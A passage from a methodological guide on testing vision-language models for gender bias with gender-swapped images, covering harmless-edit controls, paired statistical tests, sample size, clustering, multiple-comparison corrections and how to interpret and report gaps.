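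The researchers also tried a gentler control on MedPerturb, adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" to the start of every description. Gender still had no significant effect on any measure, so strict paraphrases can't fully explain the negative result. Several of the changes in writing style had larger effects than this control, but they altered far more text. The added sentence isn't perfectly neutral, because a patient who needs company may be more seriously ill.

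Mirroring a portrait doesn't make the person's qualifications seem better or their pain seem worse, as rewording a written description can. Mirroring can still matter if the picture contains writing or the question is about left and right, so the tester should leave those cases out.

### Mirroring and cropping in practice

The rest of the method for pictures is inferred from work on text, since none of the gender-swap benchmarks described so far reports an excess flip rate. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested how stable the answers to their face-edited photos were. The table combines several of their checks.

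| Harmless change | Question | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror the picture | Salary bracket | 18% |
| Mirror the picture | Level of education | 9% |
| Ask for a brief reason as well | Salary bracket | 14% |
| Ask for a brief reason as well | Level of education | 18% |
| Describe the two pictures differently | Which of two people earns more | 1 to 3% |

The rates depend heavily on the task. Choosing among six salary brackets produces many borderline cases, while the models strongly favored one answer when asked which of two people earned more. The last row understates the instability because it leaves out comparisons in which the model refused to answer or chose a different person when the order changed. A tester has to measure the harmless-edit rate on the question being audited instead of using a rate from another task.

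Mirroring the pictures changed many individual answers, but the changes largely cancelled out, and the differences between demographic groups didn't change significantly. This supports Chen and colleagues' view that the group differences don't depend on something as trivial as which way the person is facing.

However, the support is weaker than it seems. Chen and colleagues write that they mirrored all 480 pictures, but their confidence intervals fit a sample of about 80. If so, 14 of 77 usable salary answers changed, as did 7 of 80 education answers. The confidence interval for the share of salary answers that changed runs from 11% to 28%. With so few pictures, a real change in the gap between men and women could easily go unnoticed.

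They also cropped the photos to a medium view and then to a close-up, using the same crop for every version of a photo. They describe the effect on individual answers as moderate. The Jensen-Shannon divergences between groups generally changed by no more than 0.03, which they describe as small. But 0.03 is larger than any gender or race divergence in their main results, so this isn't strong evidence that the divergences are stable. The racial gaps kept the same direction but sometimes changed in size.

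The paper doesn't report how often the gender swap itself changed the salary bracket in individual pairs, and this rate can't be calculated from the averages and divergences it gives by group. A rate of 30% would be 12 points higher than the rate for mirroring, while a rate of 18% would be the same.

### Swapping in another person of the same gender

Unlike mirroring, a gender swap puts a new face in the picture, and the model's output might change because of the new face, whatever its gender. The most direct way to check is to replace the man with a different man as well as with a woman.

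*Counter-GAP* (Xie, Kocijan and colleagues, 2023) did the equivalent with text. It tested whether software could tell which of two characters a pronoun referred to, using passages from fiction in which both characters had the same gender. Each of the 1,002 passages has four versions. Two keep the original genders, with the names exchanged between characters of the same gender, and the other two have all the genders reversed. The meaning stays the same, so the software should be right on all four or wrong on all four.

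Inconsistency within genders is the share of same-gender comparisons in which the software is right about one version and wrong about the other. Each passage provides two such comparisons. Inconsistency across genders is the same share for the four comparisons between versions of different genders. The measure of bias is the difference:

$$\Delta I = I_{\text{across}} - I_{\text{within}}$$

The four systems they tested were built on language models that are now several generations old, but the pattern is still instructive:

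| System | Within genders | Across genders | Difference | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 16.0% | 20.8% | 4.8 points | 3.6 points |
| BERT-large | 10.3% | 12.6% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| SpanBERT-base | 11.1% | 13.6% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| SpanBERT-large | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Swapping names within a gender caused about four-fifths as much inconsistency as changing the gender. The remaining differences were small but statistically significant for all four systems. BERT-large's 0.5-point accuracy gap was not significant because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

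The design may exaggerate the bias because the gender swap is the larger edit, and larger edits tend to cause more flips. Exchanging two men's names changes only the names, while reversing the genders also changes the pronouns and words such as "lady". Xie and colleagues didn't match the two edits for length.

In *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?*, Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues (2026) used a similar comparison for a different purpose. They showed three open video models an episode of *The Big Bang Theory* and asked in what order a named character changed outfits. They then replaced the name in the question with another character's and kept the video the same.

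| Model | Changed answers, same-gender name | Changed answers, other-gender name |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 7% | 20% |
| InternVL2-8B | 12% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 43% |

The excess of 13 to 28 points isn't evidence of bias here, though it would be alarming in a gender-swap test. Different characters usually wear different clothes, so the answer *should* change when the name does. The models' fault is that they changed their answers too rarely, particularly when the new name had the same gender. Al-Ratrout and colleagues conclude that the models can roughly tell men from women but can't follow an individual. The excess shows only that gender affected the answer, so the tester also has to know whether gender should have affected it.

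The video study also paired each question with one randomly chosen name. The percentages are consistent with 59 questions getting a same-gender name and 65 getting an other-gender name, so the two columns come from different questions. *Counter-GAP* is the better design to follow because it applies both kinds of change to every passage.

For pictures, the equivalent would be to make four edits of each source photo, two showing different men and two showing different women, all of the same race and similar age. That gives two comparisons within a gender and four across genders, all with the same background and editor. This requires twice as many pictures as an ordinary swap, and the tester has to check that the two men look no more alike, apart from gender, than a man and a woman do.

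### Choosing a control for pictures

| Control | What it accounts for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | Sensitivity to any change in the input | Leaves the face and the traces of editing as they were |
| Slight cropping | Sensitivity to framing | May remove evidence the model needs |
| Re-editing without changing the gender | Blurring, colour shifts and other damage from the editor | The face may change less than in a gender swap |
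| Another person of the same gender | Damage from the editor and the effect of a new face | Needs more pictures and more checking |
| Changing something other than a demographic trait | Shows how large the gender effect is by comparison | The new feature may be relevant to the answer |

The best control replaces the person with another of the same gender, because this edit most closely resembles the gender swap. Mirroring the image takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to run that control first. If mirroring changes as many answers as the swap does, there is little reason to attribute the flip rate to gender. If the swap changes many more, the tester still needs a control that involves editing, since the editing itself might have caused the extra changes.

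Matching the size of the edits is harder for pictures than for text. Mirroring a picture changes nearly every pixel but almost none of the content, and replacing a face does the opposite. The size of the change in a model's internal representation isn't a reliable guide either. Jung and colleagues found that edits that changed the answer moved the representation as far, on average, as edits that didn't, but in different directions. It is safer to match the kind of edit than the number of pixels changed.

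Changing something unrelated to demographics is the least suitable control for a gender swap. Zhao and Yamasaki (2025), in *Exploring Fairness across Fine-Grained Attributes in Large Vision-Language Models*, generated pictures meant to differ in only one of 378 features and asked questions whose answers that feature shouldn't affect. Some features were demographic, such as gender or race, and others ranged from the weather to the style of a room. All five models they tested, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered more consistently when a demographic feature changed than when another kind of feature did. For o1, answers were consistent 66% of the time for demographic features and 48 to 57% of the time for the other categories.

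Zhao and Yamasaki conclude that the other features bias models more than demographic ones do. A simpler explanation is that changing the weather or the size of a crowd alters more of the picture than changing one person's gender. They also didn't compare two sets of pictures made from the same description, so we don't know how consistent the answers would have been with no feature changed. The comparison is still a useful warning that a model may react no more strongly to a change of gender than to a change of furniture.

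The tester should run any control alongside the gender swap and start from both the man's and the woman's version, because the model may be less stable for one of them. Averaging the flip rates of several different edits makes the result depend less on any one edit. The tester can also compare two harmless edits with each other as a negative control, and ask the model which gender the person appears to be as a positive control.

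### The 200 pairs again

In the invented example from the section on scoring, the gender swap changed the model's answer on 36 of 200 pairs, a flip rate of 18%. Suppose the tester now mirrors the man's picture in each pair, and this changes the answer on 32 pairs, or 16%. The gender swap had also changed the answer on 16 of those 32 pairs.

| | Mirroring changes the answer | Mirroring doesn't | Total |
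|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swap changes the answer | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Gender swap doesn't | 16 | 148 | 164 |
| Total | 32 | 168 | 200 |

The excess flip rate is 18% − 16% = 2 percentage points. The pairs that flipped both times or neither time don't affect it, so the comparison depends on the 20 pairs that only the swap flipped and the 16 that only mirroring flipped:

$$\text{excess} = \frac{20 - 16}{200} = 2\%$$

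If the swap and mirroring were equally disruptive, each of these 36 pairs would be equally likely to fall in either group. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 16, in either direction, would then occur about 62% of the time (p ≈ 0.62). The result therefore gives no reason to think that the swap is more disruptive than mirroring. It also doesn't show that they are equally disruptive, because an excess of up to about 8 points would fit the data too.

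Keeping the pairs matched makes the comparison more precise. Some questions are such close calls that almost any edit will flip the model's answer. These questions add flips to both totals, and comparing the edits pair by pair cancels those flips out. If the tester treated the 36 and the 32 as results from unrelated sets of pictures, the standard error would be 3.8 points instead of 3.0.

### A real gap with no excess

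The excess flip rate ignores the direction of the flips, so it can be zero even when the model favours one gender. Suppose that in another test of 200 pairs, the gender swap and mirroring each flip 32 answers, so the excess is zero. Mirroring makes 16 right answers wrong and 16 wrong answers right, but the model favours the man in 27 of the gender-swap flips and the woman in 5.

The model is then 11 percentage points more accurate for men ((27 − 5)/200). If each flip were equally likely to favour either gender, a split this uneven would occur about once in 9,000 tests, so the gap is almost certainly not due to chance. Readers given only the excess would see no sign of a problem.

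This can happen because a flip rate depends on how far the model's answers move, but not on whether they move in the same direction. Suppose mirroring randomly raises or lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 0.5, while making the person female always lowers them by 0.5. Both edits push the probability of the right answer across 50% in about the same number of borderline cases, but the gender swap always pushes it down.

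DeepSeek-V3.1's answers in the triage audit *EQUITRIAGE* are probably a real example. The gender swap changed about as many answers as the blind condition did, but the swap disadvantaged women about twice as often as men.

The same problem affects one of the conclusions in *Compared to What?*, which re-ran DiscrimEval, a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, on two Llama models. With the larger model, describing the person as a woman instead of a man raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 0.33, and describing the person as Black instead of white raised them by 1.00. None of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase of the same length. But the measures behind that conclusion don't account for the direction of the change. Ruling out a consistent preference also requires knowing how far the paraphrases moved the answers on average, with increases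 and decreases cancelling out.

If a gender swap changes more answers in one direction than the other, that imbalance also needs a control, because harmless edits can cause one too. When Wani and colleagues rotated their photos, 390 right answers became wrong and only 262 wrong answers became right. If only the women's photos have been edited, damage from the image editor could lower accuracy for women in the same way. Suppose accuracy is 11 points lower for women than for men, and editing each man into a different man lowers accuracy by 3 points. Then gender could explain only about 8 of the 11 points.

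## Telling bias from noise in a small benchmark

In the invented example from the section on scoring, a model was right about 162 of 200 men and 154 of 200 women, a gap of 4 percentage points. But those 200 image pairs are a sample of the pictures the tester could have used. Another 200 might have given a gap of 9 points, or one in favour of women. Before calling the model biased, the tester needs to know how often a model with no overall gender difference would show a gap at least this large by chance.

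Testers often don't check whether an apparent bias could be noise. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. Most of the methods below come from work on text-only models, but the arithmetic is the same for pictures.

### McNemar's test

The gap comes entirely from the 36 discordant pairs, on which the model was right about only the man (22 pairs) or only the woman (14). If the model had no overall lean, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test gives the probability that 36 tosses split at least as unevenly as 22 to 14, in either direction:

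$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{14}\binom{36}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{36} \approx 0.24$$

An unbiased model would therefore produce a split like this in about one in four tests, which is far too often to treat the 4-point gap as evidence of bias.

This exact version of the test is conservative. With 36 discordant pairs, a split must be at least 25 to 11 to be significant at the 5% level, and chance produces a split that uneven only 2.9% of the time. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) instead recommend a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives p ≈ 0.19 here. The usual approximation, which divides the difference of 8 by the square root of 36 and looks up the result in a normal table, gives 0.18. The tester should choose a version in advance, but all three lead to the same conclusion here.

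A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it shows which gaps fit the data:

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{(b+c) - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = 4\% \pm 5.9\%$$

The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 points in favour of women to 10 points in favour of men.

This formula can make results from small benchmarks look more certain than they are. If a model gave matching results on all 40 pairs in a benchmark, the interval would run from zero to zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that standard 95% intervals for a model's accuracy on 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Standard intervals for paired comparisons also did badly on small datasets, so the paper recommends a Bayesian method.

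Arawjo has since found that a simpler method, by Bonett and Price, was more reliable than the Bayesian one in the worst cases and produced fewer false alarms. It adds 1 to each of the two discordant counts and 2 to the number of pairs before applying the formula. For the 40 matching pairs, it gives a more sensible interval of about ±7 points. For the 200-pair example, it gives −2.0 to +9.9 points, almost the same as before.

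### How many pairs are enough?

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the true gap were 4 points, a benchmark of 200 pairs like these would detect it only about 26% of the time. A non-significant result was therefore likely whether or not the model was biased.

The number of pairs needed depends on the gap, g, and the share of pairs that are discordant, d. The standard error of the gap is about √(d/n). An observed gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out. So g must be about 2.8 times √(d/n), which gives

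$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, d}{g^2} = \frac{7.85\,d}{g^2}$$

With 18% of pairs discordant, detecting a 4-point gap takes about 880 pairs, and detecting a 2-point gap takes about 3,530. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs required. Testing a more consistent model takes fewer pairs. At 5% discordance, about 240 would be enough to detect a 4-point gap.

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 36 discordant pairs, the exact test requires a split of at least 25 to 11, a gap of 7 points. If the true gap is 4 points, every significant result in the same direction will overstate it by at least three-quarters. Published gaps from small benchmarks are therefore likely to be too large, especially if non-significant results go unreported.

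To detect the difference between 81% and 77% accuracy, a tester would need about 3,240 unrelated photos, half of men and half of women, but only 1,760 pictures in 880 gender-swapped pairs. Pairing reduces the number needed because it cancels out differences in difficulty between pictures.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives this reduction for two models that answer the same questions. When their scores have similar variance, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to the correlation between the scores. The same holds for one model answering questions about two versions of a picture. The correlation in the example is 0.46, so pairing cuts the required sample by almost half.

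Asking the model each question several times can also help if its answers vary. In a hypothetical example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that ten answers per question instead of one would reduce the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, even unlimited answers would reduce it to about 6.6 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

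Miller warns against lowering the temperature to make the answers more consistent, because this can make scores vary more from question to question.

### Many pictures from one photo

The calculations so far assume that the pairs are independent. Suppose the tester made the 200 pairs from 40 photos, editing each photo to show a man and a woman of each of five races. If the editor blurred the stethoscope in one photo every time it put a woman there, the model might make the same mistake on all five pairs, and the calculations would count those five errors as separate evidence, although they have a single cause.

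The design effect measures how much this matters:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{\text{design effect}}$$

Here m is the number of pairs per photo, and ρ is the correlation between the gender differences in pairs from the same photo. If ρ is 0, every pair adds new information, and if ρ is 1, the five pairs from a photo give no more information than one. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 200 pairs give as much information as about 67 independent pairs. The interval around the 4-point gap would then run from about −6 to +14 points.

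Even a low correlation matters when each photo is used many times. In the salary task built on FOCUS, the set of face-edited photos, each of the 48 source photos is used in 250 comparisons between a man and a woman of the same race with the same biography. If ρ were only 0.05, the design effect would be 13.5, and the 12,000 comparisons would carry about as much information as 890 independent ones. Asking 20 questions about the same picture creates the same problem.

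Miller measured how much grouping related questions together increases the standard error on real text benchmarks. MGSM has 250 maths questions in ten languages each, much as FOCUS has ten faces for each photo. Allowing for this grouping made the standard error 1.9 times as large, as if there were only about 700 independent questions instead of 2,500. The standard error tripled for a reading test with many questions per passage, but rose by only 10% for another. These figures are for accuracy, and gender differences may be less correlated because pairing already cancels part of what the versions share. Still, the problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

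It also affects the salary results for FOCUS. Chen and colleagues accounted for ten faces sharing the same photo and biography, but they treated different biographies shown with the same photo as independent. Each occupation therefore had 400 supposedly independent units but only eight photos. If the effect of gender varies from photo to photo, the reported p-values are too small.

### Resampling whole photos

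For the multiple-choice and forced-choice tasks, Chen and colleagues used a better method, the cluster bootstrap. It estimates how much the result would vary with a different selection of photos:

1. For each of the six occupations, draw eight photos at random from the eight available, putting each one back before the next draw. Some photos will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Take every edited version of the drawn photos, with all the model's answers. If a photo was drawn twice, count its answers twice.
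3. Calculate the gender gap from this new set.
4. Repeat the first three steps several thousand times.
5. Sort the results and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

Resampling individual pictures instead would break up the versions that belong together and usually make the interval too narrow.

The forced-choice results were mostly distinguishable from noise, since the interval for the gender effect excluded "no preference" in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question. For the questions about single pictures, only one of eight intervals excluded zero.

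Chen and colleagues also recalculated the results with each photo removed in turn. The gender gap in the single-picture questions kept its direction in all eight combinations and never moved by more than about 4 percentage points. They reasonably conclude that a few photos didn't drive the results. But keeping the same direction is a weak test, because a gap that is probably noise would nearly always pass it. Suppose the average gap across 48 photos is only one standard error above zero, which is well within the range of chance. Removing a photo would reverse the direction only if that photo's gap was more than 48 times the average, or almost seven standard deviations above zero.

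The cluster bootstrap can't represent kinds of photos the tester never collected. Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary bootstrap intervals were too narrow on small datasets. Arawjo advises against them below 100 items, since none of the versions tested on paired right-or-wrong data reached the intended 95% coverage. For this purpose, FOCUS has 48 items rather than 480, and only eight per occupation. A simple alternative is to average the gaps for each photo and run an ordinary t-test on the 48 averages.

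For right-or-wrong answers, a clustered version of McNemar's test also works. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* used it to compare patients' answers with their relatives' answers, because each patient-relative pair had answered many questions. Durkalski and colleagues devised the formula:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_k (b_k - c_k)/n_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \left((b_k - c_k)/n_k\right)^2}$$

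In a gender-swap test, k would be the number of source photos, and each photo would have n image pairs, of which b favour the man and c favour the woman. If every photo has only one pair, the formula reduces to the usual approximation, (b − c)²/(b + c). The formula needs a reasonable number of photos to be accurate, so it is unreliable for a test with only eight.

### Testing many occupations at once

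A tester with 20 occupations will want to know which ones show bias. If the model has no bias in any of them and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

If a model had no bias, testing each of GenderBias-VL's 486 occupation pairs at the 5% level would still give about 24 significant results by chance. A report of only those pairs would look like convincing evidence of bias.

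There are several ways to correct for this:

- **Bonferroni** divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 20 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.0025.
- **Holm** compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds less.
- **Romano-Wolf** resamples the data to see how closely the tests move together, so it can be less strict when they share pictures. Arawjo recommends it for sets of at least 30 items.
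- **Benjamini-Hochberg** compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the second with 0.10/20 and so on, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. It aims to keep the average share of false findings below 5%, rather than to avoid even one.

Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for occupations to test further, because a second test can remove false positives. Holm is the better choice if the tester plans to publish the list without a second test. The tester can also run an overall test first. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five language models on 100 orthodontic questions, tested for any difference among the models before comparing them two at a time with McNemar's test and Holm's correction.

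Chen and colleagues' 18 tests of gender and salary gave three significant results, for Llama on cooks (p = 0.001) and for Gemini on cooks (p = 0.007) and lawyers (p = 0.013). Only the Llama result remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons, whether by Bonferroni, Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg.

Correction also makes real effects harder to find. With the Bonferroni limit for 20 tests, detecting a 4-point gap in one occupation takes about 1,680 pairs instead of 880. A tester mainly concerned with one occupation, such as surgeon, can avoid needing the extra pairs by naming it as the main test before collecting any answers. The correction should cover every test the tester tried, including different models, questions and scores, because unreported attempts raise the chance of a false positive as much as reported ones do. Python packages such as *evalci* (2026) and Arawjo's evalstats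 can run paired tests and correct for multiple comparisons.

### Why an average of absolute gaps is never zero

Instead of listing results for hundreds of occupations, many benchmarks average the sizes of the gaps and ignore their direction. This makes a model look biased even when it isn't. If chance gives a model a 5-point gap in favour of male dentists and a 5-point gap in favour of female pilots, the signed average is zero, but the average absolute gap is 5 points. Adding more occupations doesn't fix this, because every gap counts as a positive number and so the gaps can't cancel out.

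The size of the effect in a benchmark built like GenderBias-VL is easy to estimate. Xiao and colleagues have 34,581 questions for 486 occupation pairs, or about 36 image pairs for each of the two jobs. Suppose that 18% of the image pairs are discordant and that gender has no overall effect in any job. Then:

1. The accuracy gap for one job has a standard deviation of √(0.18/36), or 7.1 points.
2. The score for two jobs is half the difference between their gaps, which has a standard deviation of 5.0 points.
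3. The average absolute value of a normally distributed number centred on zero is 0.8 times its standard deviation, so the benchmark would report an average bias of about 4.0 points.

This applies to scores based on the model's answers, since scores based on probabilities are usually less noisy. On the image-only test, LLaVA-1.6-13B's answer-based score was 4.5 points. Noise alone could produce that score if 23% of its image pairs were discordant, which is quite possible.

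InternLM-XComposer2's score of 9.9 is higher than chance would be expected to produce. The model was right about 78% of the time, so no more than about 44% of its pairs could be discordant, and chance would then produce a score of only about 6 points if the pairs were independent. Noise of this kind would also favour stereotypes and their opposites equally often, so it can't explain the widespread lean towards stereotypes that Xiao and colleagues found. The benchmark therefore detects bias, but its average scores overstate the amount.

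Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising how much a model's performance varies between groups, including the average absolute deviation and the gap between the best and worst groups. All six gave results that were too high on average. For the variance, the excess has a simple form:

$$\text{expected observed variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{average squared standard error}$$

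The remedy is to subtract the second term and report zero if the result is negative. For gender gaps, this likewise means averaging the squared gaps, subtracting the average squared standard error, and taking the square root. In the example based on GenderBias-VL, each score has a standard error of 5 points. If the squared scores averaged 49, subtracting 25 would leave 24, so the typical real bias would be about 4.9 points rather than 7.

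Bootstrapping such a score adds resampling noise to the noise already in the data, so even the corrected variance comes out too high. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 equal groups, with a model that was 80% accurate for every group. In 1,000 simulations, the 95% bootstrap interval for the variance never included the true value of zero, with or without the simple correction. After they also subtracted the noise from resampling, the interval included the true value 99.7% of the time. When the groups really did differ, the interval included the true value 15% of the time with no correction, 68% with the simple correction and 95% with both corrections.

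These corrections can change a study's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals indicated that the model's ability to identify high earners differed by race and by age. With both corrections, the intervals included zero.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Chen and colleagues use to compare answers about men and women, has the same defect because it can't be negative. Nearly every bootstrap resample gives a positive divergence even if gender has no effect, so the bootstrap intervals would exclude zero anyway. They did so in all eight combinations of model and question, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. In a repeated run of the salary question, the estimated divergence was 0.0062 and its interval ran from 0.0045 to 0.0167. The estimate is close to the bottom of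 the interval, as one would expect if resampling had added noise. The signed gaps are a better guide, and only one of them was clearly different from zero.

A permutation test can supply the missing baseline for almost any score. The tester tosses a coin for each source photo and, on heads, swaps the "male" and "female" labels on all the answers for that photo, then recalculates the score. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of scores to expect when the labels carry no information. If a benchmark's score is 4.5 points with the real labels and averages 4.0 with shuffled ones, it provides little evidence of bias.

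### Not significant or shown to be small?

In the 200-pair example, a company could report that its model showed "no significant difference" between men and women, even though the true gap might be as large as 10 points. With only five pairs, it could report the same for almost any model.

To claim that a gap is small, the tester needs an equivalence test, which, unlike the usual significance test, assumes that the gap is large unless the data show otherwise. The tester first decides what counts as small, for example anything under 3 points in either direction. The claim holds if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one to rule out a large gap favouring men and one to rule out a large gap favouring women.

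The table applies this test to three invented results. All three have 18% discordant pairs.

| Pairs | Right only for the man / only for the woman | Gap | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Under 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 22 / 14 | 4.0 points | −0.9 to 8.9 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 190 / 170 | 1.0 | −0.6 to 2.6 | Not shown | Yes |
| 20,000 | 1,900 / 1,700 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |

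The first two results would both be "not significant" in an ordinary test, but only the second is evidence that the model has little gender bias. The third gap is almost certainly real but small, so calling it "significant" without giving its size would mislead readers.

The tester has to set the limit before seeing the results, because anyone who has seen the interval can easily pick a limit that it satisfies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which tests whether a model's behaviour has changed, fixes its limits in advance. It also compares two samples of answers from the same model, where any difference found must be a false alarm.

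A tester needs a large benchmark to show that a gap is small. If the true gap is zero and 18% of pairs are discordant, an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 3 points requires about 1,710 pairs, and under 5 points about 620. This conclusion covers only the average over the whole benchmark, where opposite biases can cancel. To make a claim about each occupation, the tester needs enough pairs in each one.

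### What 40, 200 and 2,000 pairs can establish

The figures below assume independent pairs, 18% discordance and a single planned test. The last two columns give the sizes at which the tester has about an 80% chance of success.

| Pairs | 95% margin of error | Smallest gap the test will usually detect | Smallest limit the test can usually confirm if there is no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±13 points | 18 points | 20 points |
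| 200 | ±6 | 8 | 9 |
| 2,000 | ±2 | 3 | 3 |

The occupation scenes in PAIRS contain 40 male-female pairs. With a set of that size, the tester can expect about seven discordant pairs, and only a 7-0 split would then be significant. The test can therefore detect a model that nearly always errs in the same direction, but little else. A set this small is more useful as a trial run for finding faults in the pictures and estimating the discordance rate. That estimate will be very rough, since seven discordant pairs out of 40 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 32%. It is safer to plan the main test around the upper end of that range.

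A benchmark of 200 pairs can be enough to reject a badly biased model, but it is too small to certify a good one. The tester can detect a gap of 8 points or more, which would be a serious problem in most applications. A gap of 4 points will usually go undetected, and the results are unlikely to support a claim that the gap is under 5 points.

With 2,000 pairs, the tester can detect a gap of about 3 points or show that the gap is no larger than that, provided the pairs come from enough different photos. If the tester edited 100 photos into 20 pairs each, and results from the same photo had a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 pairs would give only as much information as about 690 independent pairs. If the 2,000 pairs cover 50 occupations with 40 pairs each, the tester can estimate the overall gap precisely, but the gap for surgeons or secretaries only very roughly.

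## Deciding what a confirmed difference means and how to report it

Suppose a tester swaps the gender of the person in 200 photos of people at work and asks a model which of two tools each person is holding. The model is right about 172 of the men and 150 of the women. It is right only about the man in 27 pairs and only about the woman in 5, a split that would almost never happen by chance. Replacing each man with a different man lowers accuracy by only 1 percentage point, so the tester can conclude that the model is sensitive to apparent gender on this task.

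To call the difference unfair, the tester also needs a reason why gender shouldn't affect the answer. Here the reason is that both pictures show the same tool. If the model is asked what is causing a patient's abdominal pain, there may be no such reason. *Compared to What?* makes clear that its comparison with paraphrases can't show whether a model is right to rely on a demographic trait.

Harm depends on what people do with the answer. An 11-point gap matters little if the model labels holiday photos, but it matters a lot if a factory uses the model to warn workers who pick up the wrong tool. Harm can also occur without a gap, since a model that wrongly labels both the man and the woman as looking ill will pass a swap test. Khazaie and colleagues tested eight models, which on average gave sound answers to 82% of the multiple-choice questions on hiring but only 57% of those on healthcare.

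### A small gap that matters and a large one that doesn't

A small gap can matter in salary advice. Suppose an assistant that can see its user's photo suggests asking for $80,000 if the user looks like a man and $78,400 if the user looks like a woman. The gap is only 2%, but if employers agree to both requests, the woman earns $1,600 less in the first year, and equal percentage rises after that will keep her pay 2% lower. The model may also advise a very large number of people.

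*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) audited this kind of advice using only text. It asked GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models to recommend a target salary for candidates who had the same qualifications but differed in gender, occupation and age. The second of its two studies made 80,000 queries, so the size of the gap in dollars is more informative than the p-value.

By contrast, a model forced to choose which of two portraits shows the higher earner might pick the man 95 times out of 100. This huge gap does little direct harm if no product makes such comparisons, and it is a poor guide to other tasks. The models tested in REFLECT strongly favoured men on income in forced choice, yet their salary recommendations showed no significant overall effect of gender. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* points out that researchers have no formal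 framework for predicting when such results will carry over to real use.

In a realistic task, the model may ignore the picture. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) describes a small pilot in which researchers asked leading models to judge job candidates and deliberately included pictures that had nothing to do with the job. The models could describe the pictures when asked, but didn't consistently take them into account in their hiring judgments, so the researchers dropped the experiment.

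If a model's answers don't depend on the picture, the absence of a gender gap may be good news for an employer who uses exactly the same prompt. But it doesn't show how the model treats men and women when the picture does influence its answers. To check whether the picture has any influence, the tester can change something visible that ought to affect the judgment. Asking the model to name the person's gender isn't enough, since the models in the pilot could describe the pictures even though their judgments didn't depend on them.

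### Is the test measuring the right thing?

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four text benchmarks made of paired sentences. It distinguishes between a test's construct, which is what the test is supposed to measure, and its operationalisation, which is how the test measures it. Either can be faulty. In the example behind the title, the context sentence is about liking Norwegian salmon, and the model has to choose between an exchange student who stars in art shows and one who stars in the football team. The benchmark labels this a test of racial stereotypes, although Norwegian is a nationality and here describes salmon rather than people.

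The researchers checked random samples of 100 tests, plus all 120 sentence templates in Winogender, the 2018 set with the paramedic. The share with none of the faults they identified was at most 6% for StereoSet, 3% for CrowS-Pairs, 22 to 38% for the two parts of WinoBias and 58% for Winogender. Some faults were typos, but others made the comparison meaningless, such as asking whether Vince had very little money because he was "poor" or because he was "rich". The scoring for two of the benchmarks also assumes that an unbiased model would prefer the stereotype in half of the pairs, without establishing that the pairs are balanced enough for this to be true.

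A gender swap avoids one of the faults, because replacing a mother with a father can show whether a model associates caring more with mothers than with fathers. StereoSet's comparison of "the mother was caring" with "the mother was mean" can't show this. But most of the other faults have equivalents in pictures. An illegible name badge harms a test in the same way as a typo, and a test described as measuring "bias in hiring" is mislabelled if its only question is who looks richer.

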